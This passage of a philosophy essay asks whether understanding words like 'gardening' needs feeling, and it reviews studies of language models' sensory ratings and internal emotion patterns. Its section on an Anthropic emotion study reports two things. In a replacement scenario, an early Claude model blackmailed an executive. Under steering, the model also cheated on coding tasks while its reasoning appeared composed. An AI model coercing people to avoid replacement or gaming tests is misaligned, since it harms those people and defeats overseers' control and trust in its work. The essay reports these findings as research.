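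Matching answers also don't prove that people have matching concepts. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), Speed, Poort and colleagues asked seventeen blind and seventeen sighted Dutch speakers to rate a hundred nouns, from "squirrel" to "sandpaper", on how much people experience each thing through various senses. On a scale from 0 to 5, the groups' average ratings for sight did not reliably differ (4.09 for blind people and 4.36 for sighted people), but the blind group rated touch higher, at 3.35 compared with 2.74.

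Earlier studies had asked participants how much "you" experience something by seeing it. Speed and colleagues asked about "people" instead, because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise rate every noun zero for sight. The answers therefore show that blind people know how much sighted people rely on sight. Similarly, the robot could rate a hundred hobbies for how much pleasure people take in them, and its ratings might match a human's exactly, though it took no pleasure in any of them.

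*Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* opens with a case described by the twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufayl. A man born blind knows his town so well that he can walk through it without a guide and recognise everyone he meets. Colours are the only things he knows just by description. When he gains his sight, he walks all over the town and finds nothing that contradicts what he believed. Even the colours are as people had told him. But the visual world is new to him, and it brings him great joy.

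Like Mary when she leaves her room, he has learned something about red that no test of his earlier beliefs would have shown he lacked. Advocates of the Requirement can fairly say that the robot gardener is in the position he was in before the change. But the man already knew what streets and markets were, though he had never seen one. Suppose the robot began to feel things and then walked past the woman with the beans. It would find that it had been right about who was gardening and why. The smell of the soil or an ache in its back might astonish it. It could say that it had never known what gardening was like, but it would have less reason to say that it had never known what the word meant.

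## What language models learn about feeling and action from text

Blind people and people who feel no pain have other experiences to reason from, so their answers can't show how much of a word's meaning someone could learn from language alone. Language models, which learn to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, are a closer test because some have learned from nothing else. If one of these text-only models correctly reports that people find gardening pleasant and do it with their hands, that information must have been in the text.

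### Four models and 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings from four models. The human ratings came from the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to picture what it stands for. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The six senses are the usual five and interoception, which is the sensing of what goes on inside the body, such as hunger. For example, "flower" has one score for smell and another for actions of the hands and arms.

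The Lancaster question asks how much "you" experience each thing. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question to ask how much human beings experience it. As with the blind Dutch speakers, the models' answers show only what they can work out about other people's experience.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. The table shows how many scales had no detectable shortfall.

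| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, including pleasantness (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Actions (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The researchers compared 22,730 pairs of people on each general scale, but only 105 on each sense and 196 on each kind of action. A shortfall is harder to detect with fewer pairs, yet they found far more shortfalls for senses and actions, so the pattern is probably real.

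All four models' pleasantness ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than people's ratings matched each other's. This is partly to be expected, because a model that has learned from millions of writers will tend to give something like the average opinion, and an average usually fits any one person better than another person's opinion does. Still, the models did well. GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, reached a correlation of 0.90 with people's average pleasantness ratings, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

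These models did well on pleasantness and badly on movement, which is the opposite of what Anderson's weaker claim would lead us to expect. If that claim were right, a machine without feeling should have trouble with whatever feeling a word involves, and much less trouble with digging and carrying. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models did badly on movement because writers seldom describe it and because people may learn about it mainly by moving. A keen gardener's letter, for example, is more likely to say that she enjoyed the afternoon than to describe how she bent her knees. Neither limitation would affect the robot gardener, which can learn about movement by using its arms.

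However, a word's pleasantness is poor evidence about its meaning, and it isn't a motive. Interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, is closer to what Anderson had in mind. GPT-4 came close to human agreement on interoception, while GPT-3.5, Gemini and PaLM fell well short. Those three did even worse on taste and smell, so interoception wasn't especially difficult for them.

GPT-4 also rated words for hand and arm action as people do, although it has no hands or arms. Unlike GPT-3.5, it was trained on pictures as well as text, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on scales related to sight. Gemini showed a weaker version of the same pattern when compared with PaLM. The companies disclosed little about how they trained these models, so pictures may not explain all the improvement. Still, GPT-4's results make it doubtful that a model needs a body to rate words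 for bodily action as people do.

### Teaching a model the answers

The models that Xu and colleagues tested are several generations old, and a later experiment shows that further training can easily close such gaps. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that did poorly on the Lancaster scales. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, no better than guessing. They trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572. Its correlation with people then exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales. The original model had given "shouter" fairly similar scores on every scale, but the retrained one gave it high scores for hearing and the mouth, as people do.

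Another version was trained only on Dutch sensory ratings. It improved on English words too, and somewhat on actions, which its training had not covered.

Training gave the model no mouth or ears, so the poor scores for movement in the earlier study don't show that a machine must move to rate such words well. The model learned from numbers to produce similar numbers for other words, so its good scores after retraining don't show that it has learned what shouting is like. Mary could likewise study a long table of how warm or cold people find various colours and become good at predicting the next entry without leaving her black-and-white room.

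The training also transferred badly between kinds of task. A version trained on questions and answers about the senses improved much less at giving ratings, and on five of the eleven scales it did no better than the original model. A person who learns that shouting uses the mouth can usually say so in an answer or mark it on a scale, so the poor transfer suggests that at least some of what the models learned was skill at one type of task.

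Much simpler programs can also predict these ratings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) used three kinds of embedding to predict the Lancaster ratings of more than 34,000 words and phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average rating every time gave a mean squared error of 0.028. A small network using the embeddings reduced this to about 0.016, and they confirmed an improvement on all eleven scales with one kind of embedding. The errors were lowest for taste and smell, but that may be because most words score close to zero on both, as Wu and colleagues point out.

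Gupta and colleagues also showed 281 students invented words, seven at a time, and asked, for instance, which three had most to do with hearing. Their program had rated "crilollering" high for hearing and "caeduseousness" high for interoception. The students' choices correlated with the program's ratings on six of the eleven scales, most strongly on interoception (0.73).

"Caeduseousness" is a made-up word, so the program and the students may both have relied on its resemblance to words like "nervousness", since English often uses such endings to name inner states. A program that can predict which meaningless words people will connect with inner feeling can't be doing so by understanding what the words mean. It might predict ratings for real words in a similar way, at least in part.

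### What comes to mind without asking

A model can give good ratings when asked about feelings but make little use of that information otherwise. The blind participants who knew the colours of fruit but ignored them when sorting it are a human example. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of difference.

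In one experiment, language models rated 751 nouns on fourteen scales, including emotion, colour and movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, not far below the estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. A person who hears "art" might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: things people sense or do, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and associated words. They checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same nouns. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did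 no better than smaller ones. The models listed more associated words and fewer emotions and inner states than people did. A further listing experiment with different words gave nearly the same result.

On the 93 words that both tasks used, the models reached 78 per cent of the human level of agreement when rating and 32 per cent when listing.

These results support Anderson's argument more than anything in the rating studies does. The models can provide information about feelings when asked, but they include less of it when they describe something freely. If the same were true of action words, a model might rate "gardening" as highly enjoyable, yet list spades, soil and compost where a person would mention the peace and quiet.

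But the study used nouns like "justice", so its findings may not apply to "gardening". The thoughts a word brings to mind are also a loose guide to its meaning. Two neighbours can agree on what "gardening" means and who is doing it, even if the word makes one think of her grandfather and the other of slugs.

The models' training as assistants may also explain some of the difference. Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then to give helpful replies. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without the second stage were moderately closer to people, though they still listed too few inner states. The comparison is imperfect because a model that only predicts text needs worked examples to attempt the task, and those examples can affect its answers.

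Stories are another way to test what models write when nobody asks about the senses. *The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) compared stories by people and by nineteen models, written in response to 1,000 prompts. It scored each story on the eleven Lancaster scales and for concreteness. Every model differed reliably from the human writers on at least ten of the twelve measures, but the differences were small.

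Most Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less sensory language than people, but Gemini models used more on most measures. Given the same prompt, a Gemini model opened with a chipped mug, lukewarm tea and rain on the window, while Phi 4 opened with a narrator who had always noticed peculiar things. None of these models has a body, so the lack of one probably doesn't explain why they differ from people in opposite directions. How much sensory detail a model writes seems to depend heavily on how its developers trained it.

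Hicke and colleagues also examined pairs of replies that developers have used for such training, with the reply people preferred marked in each pair. The preferred replies contained less language about sight, touch and the hands, which might teach a model to avoid such language. But they contained more language about inner sensations, so if other training collections are similar, people's preferences wouldn't explain why the models in the listing experiment mentioned so few emotions.

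### Patterns for 171 emotions

Besides studying the ratings and stories a model produces, researchers can examine the activity inside it as it processes text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports on this internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models.

The researchers compiled 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. To find the pattern for "afraid", they took the average activity for stories about fear and subtracted the average for all the stories. Similar emotions had similar patterns, and the patterns differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

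To check that the patterns responded to more than emotional vocabulary, the researchers gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted advice. The messages differed only in the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less active, even before the model began its reply.

They also tested the model's preferences among 64 activities by offering it two at a time. The activities ranged from helping to defraud elderly people of their savings to being trusted with something important to someone. The model tended to choose activities that activated the patterns for pleasant emotions. To test whether the patterns influenced these choices, the researchers artificially strengthened a pattern while the model read one of the options, a technique called steering. Strengthening a pattern for a pleasant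 emotion made the model more likely to choose that option.

Steering also changed the model's behavior, not only its stated preferences. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by another system and had discovered an executive's affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, it resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning remained composed.

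In Anderson's terms, these patterns play part of the role of a functional desire, because they steer the model towards some outcomes and away from others. They also show that a machine can use information about pleasantness for more than rating things on a scale. A model whose choice of activities depends partly on its pattern for joy is somewhat like a gardener who chooses roses because she expects to enjoy them.

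Anthropic states that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything", and it uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble the effects of emotions in people. Whether a state with such effects must be felt is the same question at issue in the dispute about functional valence.

Another finding is that the patterns mostly follow whichever emotion matters to the text at that moment, which makes it harder to treat them as the model's own moods. When the model writes a story about a frightened character, they reflect the character's fear, and they may reflect the assistant's situation again when the story ends. This fits Edelson's suggestion that the emotions could belong to a model of a human being inside the machine. A person's feelings can also follow a character's, as when a reader winces for someone in a novel, but the reader has feelings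 outside the novel too, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model has any outside the text.

### The same arrangement in other models

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the first part of Anthropic's study using Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. Hollowell chose a version trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories covering the same 171 emotions, and Hollowell extracted Gemma's patterns using Anthropic's method.

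Gemma's patterns also differed mainly in pleasantness. Their positions along this dimension correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of 45 of the emotion words, compared with 0.81 for Claude. With so few words, this difference could easily be due to chance. The second dimension, which separates excited states from calm ones, matched human ratings about as well as in the original study. But Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated, because it appeared only when he used all 171 emotions and the later stages of the model's processing.

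A model can evidently arrange emotions by how pleasant they are without being trained as a polite assistant, and it hardly needs to process sentences to do so. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 for pleasantness in Gemma's embeddings alone, which are the fixed numbers it uses to represent each piece of a word before considering context. Few people would think that a fixed list of numbers understands joy, so this part of the arrangement is weak evidence that the whole model does.

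Hollowell's replication didn't test steering, so it doesn't cover the evidence that the patterns affect what a model does. It also found that the patterns are imprecise. In ordinary text, more than half of them responded most strongly to a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a word like "the". Sixteen patterns related to fear picked out many of the same passages, and Hollowell describes them as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector". "Unnerved" and "terrified" have different meanings, even though they can both describe someone with a racing heart.

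Since Claude wrote all of those stories, the arrangement might have reflected Claude's way of writing about emotion. But Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar arrangement using Reddit comments written by people. The smaller Gemma and Mistral models they studied and a larger Llama model all arranged emotions much as human ratings of pleasantness and excitement do. Yet when choosing among 28 labels for a comment, Gemma was right only about 19 per cent of the time, and Mistral about 14 per cent. Both did better than guessing, but the results show that a model can have an orderly arrangement of emotions and still be bad at recognising them.

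### Predicting a feeling and grasping it

Robinson's side can cite these studies as support. Text contains a lot of information about what people enjoy, what they dread and what they feel in their bodies, and programs can extract it with no sign that they need to feel anything first. If the feeling in "gardening" is only the fact that people enjoy it, a language model can learn that as easily as it learns that trowels are small.

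A defender of Anderson could accept all these results and argue that they don't count against him, because predicting what people will say about a feeling is different from understanding how it feels. A weather computer could learn to predict from rainfall and temperature how miserable people will say a day is, but nobody would think it knew what misery was. On this view, language models make the same kind of prediction from better data.

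Both sides are right about the ratings. They show that language contains the information, which Anderson never denied, but they don't show whether the program that extracts it understands what it is rating. Poor ratings wouldn't settle that question either. Retraining GPT-4o-mini took it from bad to good on a scale without giving it any relevant experience, so its earlier failure can't have been due only to the lack of that experience.

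These models also aren't Anderson's robot gardener. The experiments tested ratings, lists, stories and inner patterns, but neither they nor AlphaGarden's trial against the greenhouse staff tested whether a machine could watch people at work and say which ones were gardening. Good results on all these tasks make Anderson's machine easier to imagine, but no single machine in these studies did everything he describes.

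A more direct test of his claim would adapt the listing task to activities with similar movements but different motives, such as digging a flower bed and digging a cable trench. It could compare people with models that have learned from film and controlled robot bodies, then present new borderline cases, like the windowsill lettuces, in which the reason for the activity matters. Anderson's suggestion would gain support if the models matched people on tools and movements but kept overlooking enjoyment and misjudging the cases that depended on it, however much text or training they received. That result would suggest that having feelings contributes something to the use of these words that descriptions can't replace.

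Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with every mention of people liking or disliking what they do removed. They would have to cut a great deal, since even seed catalogues mention the pleasure of gardening. If the second model still distinguished gardening from farming and cable-laying as well as the first, the result would favour Robinson, because it would show that the use of "gardening" depends very little on feelings, or even on facts about them.

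If the second model misjudged the lettuces and the first didn't, how people use the word would depend on facts about enjoyment, but a model could learn those facts by reading about it. Anderson could accept that outcome, because his robot already has those facts.
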